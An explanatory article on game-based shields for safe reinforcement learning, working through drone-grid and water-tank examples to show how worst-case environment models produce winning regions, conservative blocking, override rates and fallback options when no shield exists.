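# Hostile environment models and the conservatism of game-based shields

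## What is a game-based shield, and how does it picture its environment?

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a program that checks a learning agent's actions and blocks the unsafe ones. To build a shield using game theory, the designer lists everything the agent's environment might do, treats the environment as an opponent that always makes the most harmful move on the list, and computes which actions keep the agent safe even then. This guarantee covers every behaviour on the list, however unlikely. It also makes the shield conservative, since the shield may block actions that would have been safe in the environment the agent actually meets.

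Roderick Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that continuously respond to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning agents.

### The agent, its environment and the shield

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the step. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. The environment is everything the agent does not control, which for a delivery drone includes the wind and other aircraft.

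The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a probability distribution over next states that depends only on the current state and action. The agent does not know these probabilities in advance and has to learn from experience, so it will sometimes take harmful actions. Designers can reduce the reward for unsafe actions, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this does not guarantee safety, even after training.

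A shield needs two inputs, a safety specification and a model of the environment. A safety specification is a requirement whose violation always shows after finitely many steps, such as "the water in the tank never falls below one litre" or "an opened valve stays open for at least three seconds". "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety specification, because no finite stretch of flight proves it false. Standard algorithms translate the specification into an automaton and combine it with the environment model, so that every violation becomes a visit to an unsafe state. The shield then only has to keep the agent out of the unsafe states forever.

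The other input is an environment model, also called an abstraction, which is a finite description of everything the designer thinks the environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues require it to include every behaviour the real MDP can produce, though it may include others. In their example of a hot water tank, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The model contains no probabilities and omits the heater's energy use, which the agent is supposed to learn for itself.

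Leaving things out in this way keeps the model small. For a drone that must not crash, the designer can drop the temperature and the delivery address. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes the translation function this requires, which turns each of the agent's observations into a state of the smaller model. The designer must not leave out any behaviour that matters for safety. The abstract of Könighofer's 2026 lecture, *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding*, names an accurate world model as the central assumption of the method.

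A shield comes in two forms. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision. A post-shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn either form into the other, so the main question for both is which actions count as safe.

### From a Markov decision process to a game

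Könighofer and colleagues explain game-based shields with the example of a drone on a grid. Columns run from 1 in the west to 6 in the east, and rows from A in the south to F in the north. Buildings stand on some cells, including 5A and 5B, and the specification forbids flying into them. The wind blows from the southwest and sometimes pushes the drone northeast. If the drone chooses action N (north), it moves one cell north with probability *p* and one cell northeast with probability 1 − *p*. If it chooses E (east), it moves one cell east with probability *p* and one cell northeast with probability 1 − *p*. From cell 4A, for example, action N leads to 4B with probability *p* and into the building at 5B with probability 1 − *p*.

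The designer turns this MDP into a game by deleting the probabilities and keeping the transitions, so the game is the same whether *p* is 0.5 or 0.999. Each possible outcome becomes a move of a second player, the environment. For example, the drone in 3A picks N, and the environment then picks either N′, which takes the drone to 3B, or NE′, which takes it to 4B. Saying that the environment "chooses" NE′ means only that this outcome is possible in the model and that the shield has to be ready for it.

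A shield that tolerates no risk needs only the list of possible outcomes, so it loses nothing when the probabilities are deleted. Suppose a policy can lead to a crash in three steps, each with positive probability. The product of those probabilities is also positive, however small, so the policy carries some risk and a zero-risk requirement rules it out. *Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems* makes the general point that the exact probabilities are irrelevant for requirements that must hold with probability 1.

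*Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement* (2014) also covers requirements that something happen eventually. Replacing chance with an opponent can make these requirements impossible to guarantee. A wind that drops with probability 0.1 at every step will eventually drop with probability 1, but an opponent who controls the wind can keep it blowing forever. Removing the probabilities also makes a shield more restrictive than necessary when the designer will accept a small risk, as with probabilistic shields.

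### The winning region of the drone grid

The conversion produces a safety game, a two-player game that the agent wins if the play never visits an unsafe state. Its winning region is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. Könighofer and colleagues call the states outside this region dangerous.

An algorithm finds the dangerous states by working backwards from the unsafe ones. It starts with the set *D* of unsafe states. In each pass, it adds every state in which every action available to the agent has at least one possible outcome in *D*. It stops when a pass adds nothing, and the states outside *D* form the winning region. The running time grows linearly with the size of the game graph.

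The published fragment of the drone game is small enough to work through by hand. It shows the moves N and E from cells 1A to 4A but no moves out of row B, so cells 1B to 4B serve as end points. At the start, *D* = {5A, 5B}.

The first pass adds 4A to the set because both of the drone's actions there have an outcome in *D*. If the drone chooses N, the environment can respond with NE′ and send it into 5B. If the drone chooses E, it hits 5A or 5B. No action from cells 1A to 3A can lead immediately to a crash.

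In the second pass, *D* = {4A, 5A, 5B}, and the algorithm checks 3A again. Action E can now lead into *D*, because one of its outcomes is 4A. Action N leads to 3B or 4B, and neither is in *D*. A state needs only one action that avoids *D*, so 3A stays out. Nothing changes for 1A and 2A, so the algorithm stops. The winning region of the fragment is {1A, 2A, 3A, 1B, 2B, 3B, 4B}.

The shield permits an action if all of its outcomes lie in the winning region:

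| Cell | Action | Possible next cells | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | N | 1B, 2B | permits |
| 1A | E | 2A, 2B | permits |
| 2A | N | 2B, 3B | permits |
| 2A | E | 3A, 3B | permits |
| 3A | N | 3B, 4B | permits |
| 3A | E | 4A, 4B | blocks |
| 4A | N | 4B, 5B | blocks |
| 4A | E | 5A, 5B | blocks |

A simple collision check would allow action E in 3A, because that action cannot cause a crash by itself. The shield blocks it because it may take the drone to 4A, where it is too late to guarantee safety. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge.

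At runtime, the shield still only needs to check one step at a time, because the algorithm has already accounted for later steps. Every state in the winning region has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads back into the region, so a drone that starts there always has a safe move. If a drone starts in 4A, it has no safe move, and the designer must supply a fallback such as landing.

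On the full grid, moves are also possible from the cells of row B, and the dangerous set grows further. Könighofer and colleagues find cells from which the environment needs two or three steps to force a crash. A cell that is safe in the fragment may therefore be dangerous on the full grid.

### Who moves first

In the drone game, the agent picks N or E, and then the environment sets the wind. A cell belongs to the winning region if a single action works against every wind.

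Alshiekh and colleagues put the moves in the opposite order. In each round of their game, the environment shows an observation, the agent then acts, and the two moves together determine the next state. A state belongs to the winning region if, for every observation, the agent has *some* action that keeps the play inside the region, possibly a different action for each observation. This condition is easier to satisfy than one that requires a single action to work for every observation, because it can hold even when no such action exists.

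*Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* (2011) uses a two-signal example to show why the order of moves matters. The environment controls a signal *r*, the system controls a signal *g*, and the specification requires *g* to be on exactly when *r* is on at every step. A system that sees *r* before setting *g* can copy it, but if the system must set *g* first, a hostile environment can set *r* to the opposite value. The specification is therefore realizable, meaning that some strategy guarantees it from the initial state, only when the environment moves first.

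The literature names the two orders of moves after two kinds of automaton, Mealy and Moore machines. A Mealy machine's output may depend on the current input, so the environment moves first. A Moore machine's output depends only on the current state, so the system moves first. *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (2023) notes that every specification realizable for a Moore machine is also realizable for a Mealy machine, but not vice versa.

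Moving second would give the drone one more action in one situation, but would not change the winning region. Suppose a sensor signalled before each move whether a gust was about to divert the drone. Cell 4A would remain dangerous, because a gust carries the drone into 5B under either action. In 3A, the shield could permit action E when the sensor signals a gust, because E then leads to 4B, which is safe in the fragment. The shield would still have to block E when the sensor signals calm, because E then leads to 4A.

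The order of moves is therefore an assumption about what the agent knows when it acts, and the designer has to get it right. Moving second does not by itself let the agent see ahead. In the water tank, the agent observes the present water level, and the valve's effect on that level appears only in the next observation. The shield permits an action only if it leads into the winning region whatever that next observation is. A designer who mistakenly included the next second's inflow in the present observation would compute a shield for an agent that can see ahead, and the guarantee would not hold for the real one. Leaving out something the agent can see is a less serious mistake, because the guarantee still holds and the shield is only stricter than it needs to be.

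### Three reasons for a nondeterministic choice

When a model lists several next states for one action and attaches no probabilities to them, computer scientists call the choice nondeterministic. The term applies whatever the reason for leaving the choice open. In their lecture notes *Probabilistic Automata*, Katoen and Noll (2008) list several uses of nondeterminism, including representing incomplete information and an external environment whose behaviour the model does not prescribe. For a shield, it helps to distinguish between chance with unknown probabilities, another party's decisions, and detail that the model leaves out.

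The wind is random, and someone could measure its frequencies over enough flights, but the designer may not have the data. Könighofer and colleagues give this lack of data as one reason for using a game. *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2025) uses an uncertain MDP, which is a middle course between exact probabilities and none. This model gives each state and action a set of candidate distributions and lets an adversary choose from that set. If measurements showed that *p* lay between 0.90 and 0.95, the adversary could raise the immediate crash risk of action N in 4A to at most 10 per cent. The plain game corresponds to a set that contains every distribution over the listed outcomes, so its adversary can make the crash certain.

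A second drone in the same airspace is different because its pilot can react to what the agent does, so its past behaviour may be a poor guide. In *How Good Is a Strategy in a Game With Nature?*, Carayol and Serre (2020) distinguish an environment that may be hostile, such as a user, from an unpredictable "nature", which modellers often represent by randomisation.

Other open choices come from the model itself. A grid cell stands for a whole patch of sky, so drones near its eastern and western edges are in the same state, yet the same command may carry one into the next cell and leave the other where it is. The model has to include both outcomes, even if physics determines where each drone goes. Models of software have similar gaps. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a protocol in which several processes update a shared counter, where nondeterminism represents missing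 information about which process goes next.

In the safety game, all of these become arrows that belong to the environment. The backward algorithm checks only whether an arrow leads into the dangerous set, not why the arrow exists. This amounts to a single opponent who controls the wind, the other pilot and the drone's exact position within its cell, and who can coordinate all three. *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems* (2019) similarly describes the usual practice in control engineering, where one imaginary adversary combines outside disturbances with the uncertainty that comes from dividing space into cells. Its own method separates the two, treating the disturbances as random noise but still assuming the worst case for the uncertainty from the cells.

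Shield designers can similarly separate chance events from an opponent's choices. Pranger and Könighofer's tool accepts stochastic multiplayer games, which can model the wind with probabilities and the other pilot as an opponent. How to treat an arrow depends on where it came from. Designers can estimate the wind's probabilities from flight data, and they can use a finer grid to remove outcomes that exist only because the cells are coarse. Neither method predicts what the other pilot will do, so designers have to make an assumption.

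## What does treating the environment as hostile guarantee, and which useful actions does it forbid?

To maintain its guarantee, a game-based shield forbids some actions that would almost always have been harmless. The hot water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows which ones, because the shield's valve rules follow from simple arithmetic.

### The water tank

The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. As before, the inflow is 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open and zero while it is closed. The outflow is 0 to 1 litres a second. Every second the agent chooses "open" or "close", but to limit wear on the valve it must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

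The automaton for this specification treats any level below 1 litre or above 99 litres as a violation, which leaves a margin of one litre at each end. For simplicity, we assume the level is always a whole number of litres. With the valve open, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres a second. It rises by 0 when the inflow and outflow are both 1, and by 2 when the inflow is 2 and there is no outflow. With the valve closed, the level stays the same or falls by 1 litre a second.

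If the agent opens the valve at level *L*, it cannot close the valve again for three seconds, and in that time a hostile environment can add 6 litres. Opening is safe only if *L* + 6 ≤ 99, so the shield blocks it above level 93. If the agent closes the valve, the environment can drain 3 litres before the agent may reopen it. Closing is safe only if *L* − 3 ≥ 1, so the shield blocks it below level 4. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two limits.

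The agent must also have a safe move after the three seconds. If the level has reached 99, the agent closes the valve and the water cannot rise further. If the level has fallen to 1, the agent opens the valve, and an inflow of at least 1 litre makes up for an outflow of at most 1 litre. The two limits are therefore sufficient as well as necessary.

Leaving the valve as it is commits the agent for only one second, so the limits are looser than for switching it. A valve that has been open for three seconds may stay open at any level up to 97, and one that has been closed for three seconds may stay closed at any level down to 2. At level 95, the shield would let the agent keep such an open valve open but not open a closed one.

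The same reasoning works for any holding time of *k* seconds. The agent may open the valve at levels up to 99 − 2*k* and close it at levels from *k* + 1. Each extra second lowers the limit for opening by two litres and raises the limit for closing by one, because the water can rise twice as fast as it can fall. With *k* = 10, the agent may open the valve only at level 79 or below and close it only at level 11 or above. With *k* = 50, opening the valve would be unsafe even with a single litre in the tank, and no shield exists.

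### A blocked action that is almost always harmless

Suppose the real tank is much calmer than its model. Each second, the inflow is 1 litre with probability 0.9 and 2 litres otherwise, while the outflow is 1 litre with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The two flows are independent of each other and from one second to the next. The agent proposes opening the valve when the tank is at level 95.

Each second has two chances of adding a litre, one from a high inflow and one from a missing outflow, which makes six chances in three seconds. The level exceeds 99 only if at least five occur, which has a probability of 6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9 + 0.1⁶ = 0.000055, or about 1 in 18,000. In 53 per cent of cases, the level does not rise.

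| Level when the valve opens | Chance of exceeding 99 litres within three seconds | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 0 | permits |
| 94 | 1 in 1,000,000 | blocks |
| 95 | 1 in 18,000 | blocks |
| 96 | 1 in 790 | blocks |
| 97 | 1 in 63 | blocks |
| 98 | 1 in 9 | blocks |
| 99 | 47 in 100 | blocks |

The shield treats a one-in-a-million risk at level 94 the same as an almost even chance at level 99. If the unusual flows occurred in 1 per cent of seconds instead of 10 per cent, the risk at level 95 would fall to about 6 in 10 billion, and the shield would still block the action.

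### The correctness result

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that shields built from a safety game are correct. If the real environment fits the model and play starts in the winning region, every run that the learner, the shield and the environment produce together satisfies the specification. The shield also always leaves the agent at least one action.

In the proof, the shield tracks a pair of states, one from the specification automaton and one from the environment model. In the tank example, the automaton has six states, which record the valve's setting and how long it has been in place, and the model has 100 levels. This gives 600 pairs, plus two special states, for a game of 602 states. As on the drone grid, the shield permits only actions that lead back into the winning region, so a run that starts there never leaves it.

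One of the two special states represents a violation of the specification, and the other, which the paper calls a paradise state, represents an environment that has departed from its model. A departure counts as a win for the agent because the agent only has to satisfy the specification in environments that the model describes. If a burst pipe drained 3 litres a second, the tank could run dry without contradicting the proof.

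The proof doesn't use the probabilities of the environment's moves or any property of the learner, so the guarantee holds from the first step of training, even for an agent that acts at random. It also holds if the water pressure changes halfway through a run, provided that both flows stay within their ranges. A risk estimate based on past frequencies would no longer be valid after such a change.

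### The minimal-interference result

The second result is that whenever the shield blocks an action, the action would be unsafe in some MDP that fits both the model and the history so far. In that MDP, the action leads to a violation with positive probability whatever the learner does next. A shield that permitted the action would therefore be unsafe in at least one environment that the designer meant it to cover.

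The proof constructs this MDP by giving equal probability to every next step that the model allows. The shield blocks an action only if the environment then has a strategy in the game that forces a violation. Since the requirement is a safety specification, the violation comes after a finite number of steps, say *n*. If the model never allows more than *m* outcomes at a step, each of the strategy's replies occurs in the MDP with probability at least 1/*m*, and the whole sequence with probability at least 1/*m*ⁿ. The learner cannot prevent this, because the strategy has a reply to every action.

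In the MDP constructed for the tank, the level is equally likely to rise by 0, 1 or 2 litres in each second that the valve is open. If the agent opens the valve at level 95, the level exceeds 99 when the three rises add up to 5 or 6. This happens in 4 of the 27 equally likely combinations, a risk of about 15 per cent.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) expresses the same idea through strategies. If the agent can win the safety game, a minimally interfering pre-shield exists. It comes from the maximally permissive strategy, which allows every action that keeps the game in the winning region. There is a single best shield because permitting an action in one state cannot make a permitted action in another state dangerous, as both keep the game in that region.

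### Why a minimal shield can still block too much

The shield is "minimal" only among shields that are safe in every MDP the model allows. To justify blocking an action, the proof needs one such MDP in which the action is dangerous, and that MDP may be very different from the real environment. The same shield has to cover both the constructed MDP, where opening the valve at level 95 has a risk of 15 per cent, and the calm tank, where the risk is 1 in 18,000.

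The shield remains minimal even if the model is less accurate. Suppose a cautious designer wrote that the inflow could reach 20 litres a second. The level could then rise by 60 litres in three seconds, so the shield would block opening above level 39. The theorem would still apply, because some MDP that fits the new model would overflow. It guarantees that the shield blocks no more than the model requires, but not that the model is accurate.

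The classical shield tolerates no risk. According to Heck and colleagues, it never interferes with an agent that already satisfies the zero-risk specification, but it may block most of the actions that other agents choose.

### Where the conservatism comes from

The calm tank shows the effect of ignoring likelihoods. This effect matters only to an operator who would accept a small risk. One who tolerated one violation in 10,000 openings could permit the action at level 95 but not at 96. More data about how often each flow occurs would not change the shield's decision.

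Other blocked actions carry no risk, because the violation depends on behaviour that the model allows but that never happens in reality. If the pipe could not deliver more than 1.5 litres a second, the level would rise by at most 4.5 litres in three seconds, and the agent could safely open the valve at any level up to 94.5. The designer can correct this kind of error by measuring the pipe's flow, as long as the measurement establishes an upper limit.

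Coarse models also allow behaviour that never happens. Replacing the tank's 100 levels with ten bands of 10 litres would shrink the game from 602 states to 62, but the model would no longer record where the water stood within a band. It would therefore have to allow for the water entering the next band in any second with the valve open. In three seconds the water in the model could rise three bands, although the real water rises by at most 6 litres. Even if only a spill over the 100-litre rim counted as a violation, the shield would block opening the valve from level 70 upwards.

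The one-litre margins have a similar effect on a smaller scale. The original formula requires only that the level stay above 0 and below 100. If the agent closed the valve at 3.5 litres, at least half a litre would remain after three seconds and the formula would hold, but the shield blocks the action because the automaton sets the lower limit at 1 litre. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same difficulty in larger environments, where designers keep the computation manageable by using abstractions and generous estimates of the reachable states. The resulting shield may stop the agent from finding its best policy.

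A model can be too pessimistic even when every range in it is exact. The tank model gives the inflow and the outflow separate ranges, so the hostile environment may combine the highest inflow with no outflow. Suppose in the real building the inflow rises above 1 litre a second only when someone is drawing water at the full rate of 1 litre a second. The level then rises by at most 1 litre a second, and opening the valve is safe up to level 96. Measuring each flow more precisely would not reveal this connection, so the designer has to put it into the model.

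A game model can also omit constraints that link inflows at different times. If an inflow of 2 litres never occurred twice within three seconds, the largest possible rise would be 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 litres, and opening would be safe up to level 95. The 602-state game cannot represent this constraint because it does not record when the last 2-litre inflow happened. Adding a counter would make the shield more permissive but the game larger.

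The shield is also conservative because it guarantees safety forever. In the tank, this rules out few extra actions. A guarantee of safety for one second would let the agent open the valve at levels up to 97, for two seconds up to 95, and for three seconds up to 93. Longer guarantees don't lower this limit further, because the agent can close the valve after three seconds. In other systems, the difference between a finite and an infinite guarantee is much larger. If the agent had to hold each setting for 50 seconds, no shield could protect the tank forever, but a half-full tank with its valve closed still could not run dry in the next half minute.

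Small risks also accumulate over time. A valve with a one-in-a-million chance of jamming in any second has about a 0.4 per cent chance of jamming within an hour, but is virtually certain to jam within a year. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) notes that over an infinite horizon the probability of a violation is often one. The paper's shields look only a limited number of steps ahead, ten in the experiments with the arcade game Pac-Man. With such a short lookahead, the shield could not prevent Pac-Man from being encircled before finishing the game when there were three or four ghosts in the maze.

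### Ways to measure it

One measure is the share of state-action pairs that the shield blocks. For the tank, it makes sense to count only the situations where the holding rule leaves the agent free to choose. There are 99 safe levels, two valve settings and two actions, which makes 396 pairs. With the valve closed, the shield blocks opening it at levels 94 to 99 and keeping it closed at level 1. With the valve open, the shield blocks closing it at levels 1 to 3 and keeping it open at levels 98 and 99. In total, the shield blocks 12 pairs, or 3 per cent.

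Some of these blocks are necessary, so the figure measures strictness rather than conservatism. To measure conservatism, the designer has to compare the shield with one built for the real environment. In the building where a high inflow always comes with a full outflow, a shield with an accurate model would block only 8 pairs. The other 4 blocks, a third of the total, are unnecessary and count as conservatism. This comparison is easy for an invented building, but a designer who knew the real environment this well would have used it as the model.

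The share of blocked pairs also weights every state equally, including states the agent never visits. The shield never overrules an agent that keeps the tank half full, but it repeatedly overrules one that tries to keep the tank nearly full. The override rate reflects this difference by measuring how often the shield overrules a particular agent's choices.

Heck and colleagues report the opposite figure, the share of choices that the shield allows in the first 50 steps of a run. They tested four models with three agents each. A greedy agent pursued reward and disregarded safety, a timid agent had learned to prefer safe choices, and a random agent chose evenly among the available actions. The classical shield allowed between 2 and 98.7 per cent of their choices. Some of the results were:

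| Task | Agent | Chance of reaching a bad state without a shield | Choices the classical shield allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | timid | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| Drone delivery, smaller model | timid | 1.4% | 55.4% |
| Drone delivery, smaller model | random | 96.2% | 72.2% |
| Drone delivery, larger model | timid | 1.6% | 98.7% |
| Drone delivery, larger model | greedy | 91.2% | 16.0% |

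In the smaller drone model, the shield overrode almost half of the timid agent's choices, although that agent would have reached a bad state in only 1.4 per cent of runs without a shield. It overrode the far more dangerous random agent less often, so a high override rate is not evidence that an agent is dangerous. The shield intervened so often because it allows no risk, however small. A faulty model cannot explain the result, because the shield used the same MDP in which the agents acted.

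The override rate can also include the same disagreement many times. The 2 per cent in the corridor equals one allowed choice in 50 steps. An agent would produce this figure if it made one permitted move and then requested the same forbidden move 49 times, though Heck and colleagues do not say whether this happened.

The most relevant measure for the operator is usually the reward lost, which is the difference in reward between the best policy whose risk the operator would accept in the real environment and the best policy that the shield permits. This loss can be zero even when the shield blocks many actions. In the tank experiment of Alshiekh and colleagues, the heater's energy use depended on the water level and had several local minima, and the learners reached an optimal policy both with and without the shield. If the heater had used the least energy at a constant 97 litres, the same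 12 blocked pairs could have repeatedly reduced the agent's reward, because each time it closed the valve, it would have had to wait for the level to fall to 93 before opening it again.

Lost reward is harder to measure than to define because the best policies are usually unknown, so experimenters have to compare trained agents instead. Jansen and colleagues warn that a shield may restrict exploration and so lead to a worse policy. Pranger and Könighofer found the opposite effect when a worst-case shield freed an agent from having to learn how to escape a pursuer. The effect also depends on the learning setup. In one grid world, Alshiekh and colleagues found that a shielded agent learned the optimal path only if it submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for the blocked ones. Agents that submitted a single action or received penalties learned a worse path under the same shield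 rules.

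## What happens when the agent cannot win the game at all?

To build a shield, the designer needs a winning region that contains the starting state. A dangerous state, also called a lost state, is one outside this region. The starting state may be the only lost state, or every state may be lost.

### A lost start and an empty winning region

On the drone grid, cell 4A is lost but cells 1A to 3A are not. No shield can protect a drone that starts in 4A, but the designer can launch it from 1A instead. A drone in 4A may also escape by luck if it flies north and the wind does not divert it. It then reaches 4B, which is safe in the fragment, and a shield can take over from there.

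If the winning region is empty, no starting state is better than another. The agent may stay safe for years in a mild environment, but it never reaches a state from which its safety is certain.

The synthesis procedure returns no shield if the winning region is empty or excludes the initial state, because a shield must always leave the agent at least one permitted action. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, an empty winning region means that no action is permitted anywhere. If the region is not empty but excludes the initial state, the agent has no permitted action after at least one first observation.

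*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) points out that when the agent cannot win, standard synthesis outputs "unrealizable" instead of a system that meets its requirements whenever it can. The output is the same whether the agent could win from states other than the initial one or from no state at all, so the designer has to inspect the winning region to find out which.

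### The tank with a long holding time

The water tank loses its whole winning region if the agent must hold each valve setting for 50 seconds. Opening the valve is then unsafe at any level, because even from level 1 the tank can reach 1 + 2 × 50 = 101 litres before the agent may close it. Never opening the valve also fails, because the outflow can drain a litre a second until the tank is dry. An agent that starts with the valve open must eventually close it to prevent an overflow, and then it faces the same choice.

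This result would hold even without counting in whole litres or the one-litre safety margins. Fifty seconds of full inflow add 100 litres, which would overflow a 100-litre tank that already contains any water.

With a holding time of 49 seconds, the agent can still win. It keeps the valve closed until the level falls to 1 litre and then opens it, so 49 seconds later the level is at most 1 + 98 = 99 litres. The agent closes the valve once the level is at least 50 litres, so 49 seconds of outflow leave at least 1 litre. The level cannot jump past either limit while the agent waits, because it falls by at most 1 litre a second and rises by at most 2.

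The winning region shrinks slowly as the holding time increases, then disappears. A state consists of a safe level, a valve setting and the holding time that remains. With a 3-second holding time, 98 per cent of these states are winning. The share falls by 1/132 for each extra second, to 64 per cent at 49 seconds, then drops to zero at 50.

An assumption about the inflow can make the game winnable again. If the pipe never delivers more than 1 litre a second, the level rises by at most 50 litres during a 50-second holding time. The agent may then open the valve at levels up to 99 − 50 = 49 and close it at levels from 50 + 1 = 51. It can safely wait until the water reaches one of these ranges. Under this assumption, a shield exists for holding times of up to 98 seconds. At 98 seconds, the agent may open the valve only at level 1 and close it only at level 99.

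### Reading a counterstrategy

A specification is unrealizable exactly when the environment has a counterstrategy, a strategy that defeats every strategy of the agent (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, 2014).

In a safety game, the backward algorithm finds the environment's counterstrategy as it builds the dangerous set. The environment only has to respond to each action with an outcome that the algorithm added to the set in an earlier pass than the current state, until the play reaches an unsafe state.

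For the tank with the 50-second holding time, two rules are enough:

- While the valve is open, supply 2 litres a second and draw no water.
- While the valve is closed, draw 1 litre a second.

Suppose the tank is half full and the valve has been closed long enough for the agent to open it. The agent can delay the violation longest by waiting 49 seconds, until the level is 1, and then opening the valve. The level reaches 99 after another 49 seconds and 101 one second later, so the violation occurs at the 99th second.

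The designer can check these rules against the real building. If the pipe cannot deliver 2 litres a second, the assumption about the inflow is justified. If someone always draws 1 litre a second while the valve is open, the level again rises by at most 1 litre a second and the same limits apply. The designer could also assume that nobody draws water while the valve is closed. This would make the specification realizable, since the agent could keep the valve closed forever, but the real tank would run dry once someone turned on a tap.

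If the building can behave as the counterstrategy does, the model is right and the designer has to change the tank or the requirement. Li and colleagues identify both missing assumptions about the environment and physical limits, such as the range of a sensor, as causes. Blocking one counterstrategy may leave the environment with another, so designers can use algorithms that search for a sufficient assumption.

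### What each way out gives up

| Way out | In the 50-second tank | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the guarantee | Shorten the holding time to 49 seconds | Part of the original requirement |
| Add an assumption | Assume an inflow of at most 1 litre a second | Protection whenever the inflow is higher |
| Accept a bounded risk | Permit openings with a small enough risk of overflow | Certainty, even if the model is correct |
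| Do as well as possible | Choose the most promising action in each lost state | Any guarantee in lost states |
| Call a human | Raise an alarm if the worst case is developing | Full automation |

Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirements where possible. The resulting shield still protects against every behaviour in the model, and the designer knows in advance how much is given up. In the tank example, the required holding time drops by one second, and a tank two litres larger would avoid even that reduction. Other requirements are harder to relax. A drone may be unable to rule out a collision with aircraft that fly very erratically, and a specification that allowed collisions would be little use.

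For such cases, Könighofer and colleagues suggest accepting a low risk. Their example is sensors, which rarely fail but sometimes do so with catastrophic results. A model without failures is too optimistic, while one in which the sensors always fail is too pessimistic to be useful.

The calm tank from the previous section, where high inflows and missing outflows are rare, shows how large the difference can be. If the agent opens the valve at level 50 and holds it open for 50 seconds, the probability that the level exceeds 99 is less than 1 in 10²³. Yet in the game, this state is a losing one, like every other state.

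### Playing well in a lost state

The classical theory treats all strategies in a lost state as equally bad, because each fails against the worst environment. Faella (2008), in *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, argues that the choice still matters. The real environment may be random or even cooperative, and the model may give it moves it does not have in reality.

Faella compares strategies by dominance. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds in every case where the other does, and in at least one case where the other fails. A case is a starting state and a strategy for the environment. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it.

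In cell 4A, for example, flying north is the admissible choice, because flying east always ends in a building.

Bloem and colleagues illustrate the idea with the formula GF(o ∧ X i), where the agent controls the signal *o* and the environment controls *i*. GF means "infinitely often" and X means "at the next step", so *o* must be on infinitely often with *i* on one step later. This is not a safety specification, and it is unrealizable because the environment can keep *i* off forever. A strategy that never turns *o* on always fails, while one that always keeps *o* on succeeds whenever *i* is on infinitely often, so the second strategy dominates the first.

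Faella proves that a strategy is admissible exactly when it meets two conditions at every point it can reach:

- If the agent can still force success, the strategy does so.
- If success is still possible with the environment's help, the strategy keeps it possible.

These conditions are sufficient for the following reason. Suppose one strategy meets them, but another does better against some environment. Where the two first differ, the agent cannot force success, because otherwise the first strategy would have done so. An environment can therefore defeat the second strategy after its move but help the first succeed after its different move, so the second does not dominate the first.

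Admissibility is easy to achieve. Even a strategy that switches *o* on only at every thousandth step is admissible, because success always remains possible. Damm and Finkbeiner use a stricter notion, dominance, which compares strategies on fixed input sequences, so the environment cannot react to the agent. A strategy is dominant if it succeeds on every sequence on which any strategy could. Keeping *o* on is dominant, but switching it on only at every thousandth step is not, because *i* might come on only at other times.

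*Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015) points out that admissible strategies exist in all such games, but dominant ones may not. For example, no strategy is dominant if the agent must set *o* now to the value *i* will have at the next step, because either choice is right for some inputs and wrong for others. According to Bloem and colleagues, finding a dominant strategy, or proving none exists, is no harder in complexity terms than finding a winning one. If a winning strategy exists, every dominant strategy is also winning.

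A dominant strategy still depends on an assumption, even if the assumption is unstated. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) shows that a dominant strategy exists exactly when the specification has a unique minimal assumption. For GF(o ∧ X i), this assumption is that *i* holds infinitely often.

Neither notion helps much with the 50-second tank. The environment can keep the water level constant whatever the agent does, so success always remains possible and every strategy is admissible, including one that opens the valve at level 99. No dominant strategy exists if the tank starts at level 1 with the valve closed. The agent should open the valve at once if the inflow and outflow are both steady at 1 litre a second, but wait if those steady flows come only after 50 seconds of full inflow and no outflow.

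Faella also considers maximizing the probability of success against an environment that picks its moves uniformly at random. This does not distinguish between the tank strategies either, because they all fail with probability 1 given unlimited time. The agent needs a criterion with a time limit, such as the probability of avoiding failure for the next hour. Könighofer and colleagues mention a fallback that fits this idea, where the shield permits only the safest available action when it is outside its winning region.

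### Calling a human

Li and colleagues use the counterstrategy to decide when a person should take over. In their example, the road is divided into squares, and car A has to keep car B in view while car C drives nearby. Cars A and C can move up to two squares per step, and car B can move one. Car C can block car A's view and path within two steps, so no automatic controller can guarantee that car A will keep following car B.

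Their design adds an advisory controller, which monitors the environment and alerts the driver when to take over. It should do so only when necessary. If the driver needs *T* steps to respond, the alert must come at least *T* steps before any unsafe state, and the automatic controller must keep the car safe for the next *T* − 1 steps. As Bloem and colleagues explain, the advisory controller tracks whether the environment's behaviour matches the counterstrategy. It raises no alarm while the environment behaves less harmfully than the counterstrategy would.

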